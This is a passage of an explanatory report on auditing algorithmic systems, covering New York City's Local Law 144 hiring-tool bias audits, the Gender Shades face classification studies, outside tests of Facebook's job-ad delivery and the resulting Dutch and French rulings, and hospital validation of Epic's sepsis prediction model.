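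The published impact ratio can differ greatly from the ratio of actual selection rates. Suppose 100 men and 100 women take a test, and 50 of each score above the median. The published ratio is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 15 of them are men, the selection rates are 15% for men and 5% for women, and the ratio is 0.33. An auditor could follow the law exactly without finding this disparity.

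The law sets no passing score for any of these figures. According to JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, the city's guidance does not require employers to act on an audit's results. An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as ending in a conclusion about whether a standard was met, so by their definition these exercises are closer to compulsory evaluations.

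The law relies on publicity, which lets job seekers avoid employers whose tools look biased and gives employers a reason to choose fairer tools. Other laws against discrimination still apply. JD Supra describes an amendment to New York State's human rights law that concerns practices with a discriminatory effect, including whether a less discriminatory practice could have met the same business need. An employer that published a poor ratio and did nothing might struggle to answer that question in court.

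### Eighteen reports from 391 employers

Publishing audits works only if people can find them. In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the audits. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, about as long as a determined applicant might. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

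Researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 had posted a notice.

Wright and colleagues don't call these numbers mass disobedience, because outsiders who find no report or notice can't tell whether an employer has broken the law. They call this situation "null compliance". The employer might not use a covered tool, or might have decided that its tool was exempt. It might never have heard of the law, or still be looking for an auditor. It might also have put the report somewhere hard to find on its website, sent its notices by email, or kept its audit private.

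We don't know how many of the 391 employers used tools the law covers, so we can't tell what share of covered employers published an audit. The 18 that published one could be all of the covered employers, or only 9% of them if 200 were covered. Of the 26 employers that completed the researchers' survey, 23 said that the law did not apply to them, but nobody outside those companies could verify this.

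Most of the employers in the sample had recently hired graduates of Cornell University, so the study provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The students did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sent only to applicants.

Some employers seem to have withheld bad results. Nine of the 386 impact ratios in this study's published reports were below 0.8, but in a companion study by Groves and colleagues, people in the audit industry said that many hiring tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several audit firms had clients that paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the results. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two demographic groups before the students began their search. The employer did not reply when the researchers asked about the report, and it may have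 removed it because it had stopped using the tool.

Withholding a report can make financial sense. At $1,500 a day, a single continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more. The law requires an employer with a poor ratio to publish the statistic that a rejected applicant's lawyer would want, and it provides no protection in return. O'Neil's clients worried about creating such evidence when audits were voluntary, and compulsory publication gives them more reason to worry.

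Even published audits were of little use to applicants. The students clicked through an average of 17 to 19 pages in their searches, and only 31% of the documents they thought might be audit reports actually were. None of the reports explained the figures well enough to help someone decide whether to apply. An applicant who understood the figures still wouldn't know whether a human recruiter was more biased than the tool, because no law requires audits of human recruiters.

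### Inside the published audits

Gerchick and colleagues, a team from the American Civil Liberties Union and several universities, searched for longer and read the audits more closely. Between July 2023 and early November 2024, they collected every audit they could find, 116 in all, from 44 reports. They count each combination of tool, employer, year, auditor and job as a separate audit, so one report can contain many. The search took hundreds of hours, partly because the city keeps no central collection. Some employers also posted each new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results.

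The team found that 53% of audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is a share of audits, while the earlier study's nine in 386 is a share of individual ratios. A full audit can report more than 20 ratios, one for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination. If 20 ratios each had an independent 3% chance of falling below 0.8, an audit would have a 46% chance of containing at least one such ratio. The later study also covers many more audits.

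For the same reason, the 53% figure doesn't mean that about half of the tools discriminate. Ratios for small groups can also fall below 0.8 through sampling error alone. Gerchick and colleagues therefore looked at each breakdown separately, such as the results by race for one tool, and found a ratio below 0.8 in 23% of them. None of these low ratios came from comparisons of men and women alone. In 41% of the breakdowns with a low ratio, a group of non-white applicants had a rate below four-fifths of that for a group of white applicants. The rest showed no clear pattern.

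The data behind the ratios may be a more serious problem. Auditors used records of real candidates in 75% of the reports and "test data" in 16%. The researchers could not tell which kind was used in the remaining 9%. The city allows test data when there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit, but it lets the auditor decide where the test data comes from.

Some auditors produced applicants' scores with a random number generator instead of the hiring tool. The resulting impact ratios do not measure the tool's bias, so a favourable result provides no assurance that the tool is fair. In another audit, the test data gave every group the same selection rate. An employer could publish either kind of audit, and a reader who looked only at the table of ratios would see nothing wrong.

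Real records can also mislead, because the law lets an auditor pool data from different jobs and from several employers that use the same tool. Those employers may set different cut-off scores and attract different applicants, so pooling can hide disparities, as pymetrics' overall figures hid them between jobs. An employer may rely on an audit that contains little or no data from its own hiring, and Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report.

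They also noticed identical results in reports from different companies. Reports on HireVue tools from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to draw on the same underlying analyses, all by DCI Consulting Group. This may be legal under the rules on pooling, but someone who reads four favourable reports may think that each employer checked its own hiring.

Auditors calculated the impact ratio in different ways. Each group is supposed to be compared with the most selected one, so no ratio should exceed 1.0, but 54% of audits contained one that did. Most of these came from DCI's method of combining data. Another auditor appears to have left groups that made up less than 2% of the sample out of the comparison but still reported ratios for them. Gerchick and colleagues excluded two HackerRank tools, one of them a plagiarism detector, from their analysis of ratios because a candidate would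 not want to be selected by them.

Basic facts were often missing as well. The law requires employers to disclose when they first used a tool, but the researchers could not find that date for 86% of audits or identify the job for 62%. Without a version number or similar details, they also had trouble telling whether year-to-year changes in the ratios reflected changes in the tool.

Companies made broad claims despite these gaps. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", though the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic information was missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool in any respect. The law sets no pass mark, so readers had no official standard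 for judging these verdicts.

### Applicants of unknown race or sex

Applicants can usually decline to give their race or sex. Auditors leave those who decline out of the impact ratios, but must state how many they left out. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had missing information, and in several, the people left out far outnumbered those included.

Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. Suppose a group has n known applicants, of whom the tool selected s, and another x applicants are of unknown group. If all x belong to this group, its true selection rate must lie between two extremes:

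s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

The lower bound on the impact ratio assumes that the tool rejected all the unknown applicants, and the upper bound assumes that it selected them all. Each bound is the selection rate in that case divided by the top group's rate, assuming the top group's rate stays the same.

Suppose a tool selected 45 of the 100 applicants known to belong to a group, and the top group's selection rate is 0.5. Another 50 applicants' group is unknown. The table shows how the ratio changes under different assumptions about them.

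| Assumption about the 50 unknown applicants | Group's selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor leaves them out | 45 / 100 = 0.45 | 0.90 |
| All belong to the group; tool rejected them all | 45 / 150 = 0.30 | 0.60 |
| All belong to the group; tool selected them all | 95 / 150 = 0.63 | 1.27 |
| Ten belong to the group; tool rejected all ten | 45 / 110 = 0.41 | 0.82 |
| Ten belong to the group; tool selected all ten | 55 / 110 = 0.50 | 1.00 |

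The published ratio of 0.90 is above the four-fifths line, but the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.60 to 1.27. Even at 1.27, one group would fall below the line. This group would have the highest selection rate, and the former top group's impact ratio would be 0.5 / 0.63, or 0.79.

The last two rows make the milder assumption that unknown applicants are spread across groups in the same proportions as known ones. The group makes up a fifth of known applicants, so it gets ten of the 50 unknown ones. The ratio then stays above 0.8 even in the worst case.

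In the real audits, 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8 if all the unknown applicants belong to the group in question, but only 28% could be if they are spread like the known applicants. Both figures are worst cases, so neither is an estimate of how many tools violate the four-fifths rule. Gerchick and colleagues think neither assumption is likely to hold exactly. People who decline to state their race may well differ from those who do, but they are very unlikely to all belong to a single group.

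An auditor could narrow the range with little extra work, because the employer knows whether the tool selected each applicant even when it doesn't know the applicant's race. Suppose the auditor reported that the tool selected 20 of the 50 unknown applicants. In the worst case for the group, it now includes all 30 of the rejected applicants and none of the selected ones, so its selection rate is 45 / 130 and the ratio is 0.69. In the best case, it includes only the 20 selected applicants, so its rate is 65 / 120 and the ratio is 1.08. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors publish selection rates for people of unknown group, which the law does not currently require.

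### How the city has enforced the law

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law. This is a weak method because applicants seldom know that a tool has assessed them, let alone whether the law covers it. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published their study, and Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement actions when they published theirs.

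In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review that called the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper. The Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline to ask about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

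The state auditors also repeated the department's review of 32 companies. The department had found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors who did them, the data and methods, and the way employers had posted the results. If all 17 are real and include the one the department found, the department caught about 6% of them.

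The true gap may be larger, because the 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, which researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. An employer that had ignored the law altogether would not have been on either list. However, the 17 were potential violations, and the department did not accept that non-compliance was widespread.

The department rarely used the help available to it. When it judged the 32 companies, it did not follow its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office. Wright and colleagues had understood the law to give the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that it has this power and rarely uses it.

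The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better training, closer reviews of bias audits and more use of technical experts. Citing limited resources, it declined to investigate why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or pursue all the potential violations that the state had identified. Timko and Schmidt's account comes from DCI, which sells these audits and benefits when employers expect stricter enforcement, but it covers what the department refused to do as well as what it promised.

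The department has been more aggressive in 2026 under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes a judgment of more than $2.2 million in penalties against an employment agency that had charged job seekers prohibited fees. The city also settled with food delivery platforms over minimum pay for more than $5 million, but neither case involved bias audits.

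The department may turn to hiring tools next. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The firm also describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, which could ease the shortage of resources the department had complained of. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine stressed enforcing existing laws in an autumn speech. It is unclear whether the department has fined any employer under Local Law 144. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

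### What the law has produced, and how auditors would change it

Despite these faults, the law has made public information that companies used to keep to themselves. Readers of HireVue's voluntary 2020 audit had to accept non-disclosure terms, but anyone can now read and quote the audits that its customers post. Gerchick and colleagues combined the results of all 116 audits into an open dataset. They could find the random scores and the duplicated results only because the law had forced employers to publish their audит results. Many of those employers also published ratios below 0.8, which few would have had reason to do voluntarily.

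Wright and colleagues think the law's main benefit may be what it makes companies do internally. To comply, an employer has to find out which tools it uses, measure their results and discuss whether it needs them. One company told the researchers that it had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York City because of the law. Dropping the tools removes any bias they added to hiring, but applicants are better off only if whatever replaced them is fairer, and nobody has measured that.

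Some proposals for reform come from the audit industry. Filippi and colleagues, from the audit firm Holistic AI, suggested statistics that take better account of cut-off scores and are more reliable when data is unevenly distributed. These would help with cases like the one above, in which equal numbers of men and women score above the median but few women reach the top 20. Lam and colleagues, whose organisation often performs these audits, want auditors to reach an explicit conclusion, as financial auditors must, and to examine how a company governs its tools. Auditors have a financial interest in longer audits, but both ideas address real weaknesses in the current reports.

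Audit providers interviewed by Groves and colleagues also reported trouble getting the data they needed, and feared that the law's vague wording would let bad actors choose flattering data or comply in name only. Gerchick and colleagues suggest that future laws could let auditors run any tests they like on a system remotely, without seeing the vendor's proprietary model weights. This would suit New York's arrangement, in which the vendor controls the tool and the employer hires the auditor.

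Better statistics won't help if an employer decides that it is exempt or keeps the report private. Wright and colleagues would therefore apply the law to any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. They also discuss a minimum impact ratio and some legal protection for employers that disclose poor results. A minimum would give the audits a standard, but it would also give employers more reason to withhold a poor result. Legal protection would encourage disclosure but disadvantage applicants who might need the evidence to sue.

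Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register a valid audit with the enforcement agency before they use a covered tool, and that the agency publish all the audits in one place. Registration, combined with a broader definition of covered tools, would resolve much of the uncertainty that Wright and colleagues encountered. An inspector who found an employer using a scoring tool could check the register for an audit, and a missing entry would be evidence of a violation.

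## Face recognition and job advertising: bias found without the company's consent

Employers in New York choose their own auditors, and some have kept poor results private. When outsiders test a product without the company's consent, the company can't limit what they test or withhold the results, but it has no duty to cooperate or fix anything. Outsiders have tested face analysis software and Facebook's job advertising this way and found large differences between groups in both. The makers of the face software released better versions within months. Facebook's owner, Meta, changed its advertising system in the United States but rejected a French ruling against it.

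### How Gender Shades tested face software

For *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial gender classification products in April and May 2017. Microsoft made one, IBM made another, and a company based in China made the third, Face++. Gender classification software guesses from a photograph whether a person is male or female, whereas face recognition software tries to identify the person.

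The researchers built a new set of photographs because existing sets included few dark-skinned women. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark, 79.6% of the people had lighter skin and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women. The new set consisted of official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries with a high share of women in parliament. Three people labelled the photographs by sex and by skin type, using a six-point scale from dermatology, and a dermatologist decided the final skin labels. The researchers combined the three lighter types and the three darker types so that a one-step error in labelling skin type would usually make no difference. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the new set.

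| Product | Error rate, everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Microsoft could truthfully have claimed almost 94% accuracy on these photographs. But overall accuracy depends heavily on who is in the test set. On a set with IJB-A's mix of people, the same error rates for the four groups would raise Microsoft's overall accuracy to about 97.8%, even though its system would still misclassify one in five darker-skinned women. Testing by sex or skin type alone would also have understated the problem. Microsoft's error rate was 10.7% for all women and 12.9% for all darker-skinned people, but 20.8% for darker-skinned women.

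Gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance. The set contained about 270 darker-skinned women, so sampling error might move Microsoft's 20.8% error rate for them by about five percentage points in either direction.

Photo quality was a more plausible explanation, because the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. To test it, Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, which had good, consistent portraits of both lighter- and darker-skinned members. Microsoft's product made no mistakes there on men or lighter-skinned women, but misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women. Photo quality is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, though the check was small. Only about 27 of the 437 South Africans were lighter-skinned women, so the true error rate for that group could still be as high as about 10%.

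The check also doesn't prove that skin colour itself caused the errors. The researchers suggested that darker skin might go together with facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the companies' training data. An auditor with black-box access could not tell these explanations apart.

### Companies the study named, and two it did not

The researchers sent their paper to the three companies in December 2017 and published it with the companies' names in February 2018. IBM took 66 days to release a new version, Microsoft 189 and Face++ 190. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the same photographs and added products from Amazon and Kairos (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019).

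| Product | Darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Everyone, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

All three named companies had improved most on darker-skinned women, though every product still had its highest error rate on this group. The number of these women misclassified by Microsoft's product had fallen from about 56 in 2017 to about four.

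The table can't establish how naming companies affected their error rates. That would take results for named and unnamed companies both before and after publication, and nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017. Their 2018 results resemble the named companies' results from a year earlier, as we would expect if companies made repairs only after someone named them. But Amazon's error rate might equally have started at 50% and fallen a great deal. The companies also differed in other ways. The researchers had picked the first three partly for their market share, but added Amazon because it was promoting its software to police, and Kairos because it had publicly engaged with the study.

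The audit probably caused at least some of the improvement. IBM and Microsoft both cited Gender Shades when they announced their updates. The largest gains also came where the study had found the largest errors, although this is weaker evidence than it seems, because error rates near zero had little room to fall. General progress in the field could have helped too, but it doesn't easily explain why Microsoft's error rate fell to 1.5% in 15 months while Amazon's stood at 31.4%.

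It is less certain how much the products improved outside the test. The researchers had not given the companies the test photographs, but the paper contained enough detail for a company to rebuild the set and tune its product to those photographs. The results also depended on which answers the testers counted. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM counted only the answers its software gave with more than 99% confidence, while the researchers counted every answer. IBM's figure would have badly misled a customer who relied on every answer.

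IBM tried to correct the bias by building a more diverse set of faces from photographs on Flickr, but the people in them had not agreed to appear in a face recognition dataset. In June 2020, during protests over racial injustice in the United States, IBM left the face recognition market. Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until a federal law governed the technology. Campaigners had cited Gender Shades in their letters to companies and officials, but the protests make it hard to say how much the audit contributed to these decisions.

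### Subgroup tests of face recognition since 2018

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly tests face recognition software from many vendors. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that for years these tests did not measure demographic differences. NIST had the access and expertise to find such differences, but had left them out of scope.

In 2019, NIST published such a comparison for 189 algorithms, covering most of the industry. It examined verification, in which software decides whether two photographs show the same person, as when a phone checks its owner's face. False positives, in which the software accepts a stranger, were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm. African American women often had the highest rates. The improvements in gender classification therefore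 did not show that face recognition as a whole had become fair.

NIST still publishes results by demographic group, so buyers can now compare vendors without waiting for an academic study. The 2019 figures are not a reliable guide to the error rates of current products. A good laboratory result also doesn't guarantee good performance in use, where cameras are worse and each customer sets its own match threshold.

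Companies can also use these tests in their advertising. Clearview AI, which sells face recognition to police, claimed perfect accuracy across all demographic groups, as measured by a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. Raji and colleagues object that the claim did not address legal challenges over how Clearview had collected its photographs. Their objection resembles the audit-washing complaints about commissioned audits, except that Clearview borrowed an outsider's method instead of hiring an auditor.

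### Testing who sees a job advertisement

Advertisers on Facebook choose who is eligible to see an advertisement. Facebook's delivery algorithm then selects which of those people to show it to, using data such as their past behaviour.

The campaign group Global Witness tested Facebook's delivery algorithm by buying advertisements for real British vacancies for nursery nurses, pilots, mechanics and psychologists. According to The Independent's *Facebook accused of allowing sexist job advertising by campaign group*, the group asked only that the advertisements be shown to adults in the UK and left the rest to Facebook. Global Witness reported that women made up 95% of the audience for the nursery nurse advertisement and 77% for the psychologist advertisement, while men made up 75% for the pilot advertisement.

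The group ran similar tests in several countries, including France and the Netherlands, in 2022 and 2023. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that, in the combined results, men made up 90.9% of the audience for jobs that men typically hold, such as mechanic, and women made up 78.6% of the audience for jobs that women typically hold, such as preschool teacher.

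Meta could object that more women than men are qualified to be nursery nurses, so a mostly female audience might reflect qualifications and not bias. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for discrimination in algorithms delivering job ads*, designed a paired test to rule this out. They ran two advertisements at the same time for similar jobs at two companies, one of which employed a larger share of women.

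Suppose two companies advertise for delivery drivers, and the audience for one advertisement is 30% women while the audience for the other is 50% women. The jobs need the same qualifications and the advertisements run at the same time, so neither qualifications nor the mix of people online can explain the difference. The platform may instead be favouring the people it predicts will engage with each advertisement, or reproducing a bias in its training data. Imana and colleagues found this kind of difference on Facebook but not on LinkedIn. Their test was black-box, so the LinkedIn result is only weak evidence of fairness.

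### Why limits on advertisers missed the bias

Meta told CNN that it already barred advertisers in the United States, Canada and more than 40 European countries and territories from targeting job advertisements by gender, Dotto reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*. But Global Witness had not asked Facebook to favour either sex, so the rule did not apply to its advertisements.

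Suppose 1,000 adults are eligible to see an advertisement for mechanics, half of them women, and the advertiser can pay to reach 100. If the delivery algorithm picks the people most likely to click, and most past clicks came from men, it might pick 90 men and 10 women. Women who never see the advertisement can't click on it, so men will again appear more interested in the new data. An employer who noticed this couldn't correct it by paying to reach more women, because the rule forbids targeting by gender.

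Blasco-Arcas and Lee (2026) argue in *Sceptical by design* that Meta, advertisers and regulators all looked for bias in the advertisers' choices, and that nobody looked for it in how the ads were delivered. This explains why the controls failed, but it understates Meta's responsibility. The law firm Gupta Wessler, which represents complainants in a US case, says that Facebook had earlier acknowledged the risk of bias in delivery and agreed to study it, without committing to act.

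In the same case, only 6% of the people shown an advertisement for truck drivers were women, although women made up 54% of users interested in job hunting. If those users were the eligible audience, a woman was about one-twentieth as likely as a man to see the advertisement, an impact ratio of about 0.05. The figures come from the complainants' lawyers, and users interested in job hunting were not necessarily interested in driving a truck.

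### The Dutch and French rulings

Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organisation, took the evidence to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. On 18 February 2025, the Institute ruled that Meta's Irish subsidiary had indirectly discriminated by gender. Indirect discrimination is the European counterpart of disparate impact in US law.

Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*, an account by the complainants' lawyers, explains why the Institute did not need to know exactly how the algorithm worked. Global Witness's tests established a presumption of discrimination, which Meta then had to refute but did not. The Institute also held that Meta had a duty to monitor for and counteract stereotyping by its algorithm, and had not shown that it did so. Meta had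 acknowledged that gender could be among the data the algorithm used.

Placing the burden of proof on Meta addressed the main weakness of an uninvited test. Global Witness could show who saw its advertisements but not why, and only Meta had the data to offer another explanation. Meta would have had to disclose more about its system to refute the presumption, so a company that bears the burden of proof has less to gain from secrecy than one whose critics must prove the whole case.

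France's equality body, the Défenseur des Droits, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025, after complaints involving Global Witness and the Fondation des Femmes. It recommended that Meta make its job advertising non-discriminatory and gave it three months to report what it would do. "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options," a Meta spokesperson said, according to NDTV's *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*. Meta had declined to comment on the Dutch ruling.

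Neither ruling came with a fine. The Dutch ruling is not legally binding, though experts told CNN that a court would have to take it into account if the case went further. A Dutch lawyer said the ruling could also lead the data protection regulator to impose fines or order changes to the algorithm.

Meta has made changes where it faced stronger legal pressure. In 2022, it settled a US Justice Department case over housing advertisements and agreed to build a system to address discrimination in their delivery. Dotto reported that by the time of the Dutch ruling, Meta had also changed the algorithm for job and credit advertisements in the United States. Rosie Sharpe of Global Witness called it "outrageous" that Meta had not done the same in other countries. The American changes are strong evidence that a remedy was technically possible, but they don't show how well it works.

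### Which uninvited audits led to change

In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) looked for the consequences of audits by many kinds of auditor. They collected 341 academic studies from 2018 to 2022, then examined a selection of journalists, campaign groups, government bodies, law firms and consultancies. They counted a broad range of effects, from press coverage to fines and product withdrawals.

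They judged journalists the most effective, crediting investigations by ProPublica and The Markup with influencing the settlement over Facebook's housing advertisements and ending the use of an algorithm for allocating liver transplants that favoured rich, urban patients. Campaigners and lawyers also had clear successes, often in court. The American Civil Liberties Union won an injunction against welfare cuts in Idaho that an algorithm had determined, and the legal group Foxglove helped stop the British government from using an algorithm to grade school-leaving exams. The UK's data protection regulator, which can impose penalties itself, fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data.

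Academic audits more often had no clear effect, though Gender Shades was an exception. Only 14% of the abstracts for studies of products, models or algorithms mentioned "accountability", while 32.5% mentioned some form of "bias". Birhane and colleagues found that the academic audits with the most visible results tended to name their targets publicly and attract attention from journalists, activists or regulators. The effects of consultancies' audits were mostly unclear, partly because the firms publish little about their work.

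Birhane and colleagues' comparison doesn't show what share of each group's audits succeed. It sets hundreds of ordinary academic papers against two of the best-known newsrooms in the field, and a failed investigation is less likely to become well known. A consultancy may also have persuaded a client to fix a fault that neither of them disclosed. The researchers concluded that an audit's target, goals and communication could matter more than who carried it out.

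The Facebook cases support that conclusion. Global Witness's test was simple, but the group named one company, said what it wanted changed and took the results to bodies that could rule on them. Persuading Meta to change was still harder than finding the bias.

### Access, legal risk and the pull of famous products

Testers working without a company's consent can examine only what they can access. Buolamwini and Gebru did not test Google because it offered no public gender classifier at the time, and none of the companies they tested said what data its classifier was trained on. Meta did not answer CNN's questions about how it trained its advertising algorithm. A company can use these gaps to dispute a finding, and the testers usually have no way to settle the dispute.

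Legal risk also limits what outsiders try. Someone who creates fake accounts or collects data automatically may breach a company's terms of service, and in the United States may face a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law. Birhane and colleagues warn that companies may also retaliate against outside auditors. Gender Shades reduced these risks by using the software as a paying developer would, and Global Witness did so by buying advertisements for real jobs. Neither approach works for products outsiders can't buy or use, such as software that a hospital or employer runs internally.

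Testers also have good reason to choose famous companies, because bias at Microsoft or Facebook affects more people and gets more press. Lesser-known products are tested less, and a company that is tested may fix its product only for the task and groups in the test. NIST can cover far more of the market because vendors submit their algorithms to it, but it can't make them fix the problems it finds.

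## The Epic sepsis model: reliability tested by outside hospitals

A hospital can test software that outsiders can't access by comparing the software's predictions with what later happened to its patients. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan did this with a model made by Epic Systems, a major supplier of electronic health records. The model warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. It performed much worse at Michigan than Epic had reported.

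In ISO's terms this was a second-party audit, because the hospital was Epic's customer. But the researchers chose their own tests and published the results.

### A warning score for every patient

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. About a third of the patients who die in American hospitals have it. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague. Tom Valley, an intensive care doctor quoted in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024), says it can be hard to tell who can go home with antibiotics and who may need intensive care.

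Epic's model reads a patient's electronic record and calculates a risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes. If the score reaches the threshold the hospital has set, staff receive an alert. Epic developed the original version with data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model did not have to pass Food and Drug Administration review, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, and no formal system tracked how well it worked across hospitals.

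Epic told customers that the model had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, meaning the model would rank a patient with sepsis above one without it about four times in five.

### What the Michigan researchers found

The researchers validated the model on new data. In this method, an auditor collects a finished model's predictions for people whose data was not used to develop it and compares them with the actual outcomes. The auditor needs good outcome records but no access to the model's internal workings.

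The Michigan study covered 38,455 hospital stays by nearly 28,000 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. The researchers counted only scores from before a patient met the sepsis criteria. The model's AUROC was 0.63. With the alert threshold at 6, the results were as follows:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
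| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 843 of the 2,552 patients who had sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%, so it missed two-thirds of the cases. It flagged 6,971 patients in all, and 12% of them had sepsis (its positive predictive value), so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one case. That assumes they checked each patient only once. If they had checked every time the score passed the threshold, looking for sepsis that would begin within four hours, they would have needed 109 checks per case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*.

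The absence of an alert was not very reassuring either, because patients without one still had a 5.4% chance of sepsis, compared with 6.6% for all patients.

Of the 843 sepsis patients the model caught, all but 183 received antibiotics in time. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model caught 7% of the patients whom clinicians had missed, but 183 is 7% of all the sepsis patients. About 40% of the 1,709 patients the model missed also went without timely antibiotics. The model therefore flagged roughly a fifth of the patients who did not get timely antibiotics and so most needed an alert, which is better than 7% but still poor.

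The original model also did badly outside Michigan. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024), Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues tested it in two county emergency departments. Its sensitivity was 14.7%, its positive predictive value was 7.6%, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

### Why Epic's results were better

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap between the tool's claimed and measured accuracy to differences over what counts as sepsis and when it begins, and did not accuse Epic of miscalculating.

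Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use inconsistently. The Michigan team used clinical criteria close to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) later tested the second version of Epic's model on the same 198,494 hospital visits under different definitions. The AUROC was 0.85 under a CDC definition, 0.89 under an international one called Sepsis-3 and 0.94 under one based on Medicare's rules. The number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, depending on the definition.

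The patients also differed, since none of the three health systems that supplied Epic's data was Michigan's. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the original model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) later ran the original model at four health systems under a single definition. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so the same model could perform as well as Epic claimed at one hospital and about as poorly as Michigan found at another.

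The choice of time window made an even larger difference. Epic had defined the onset of sepsis as the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. But a warning is most useful before anyone suspects sepsis. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan and scored the original model three times, each time excluding more of the later predictions.

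| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
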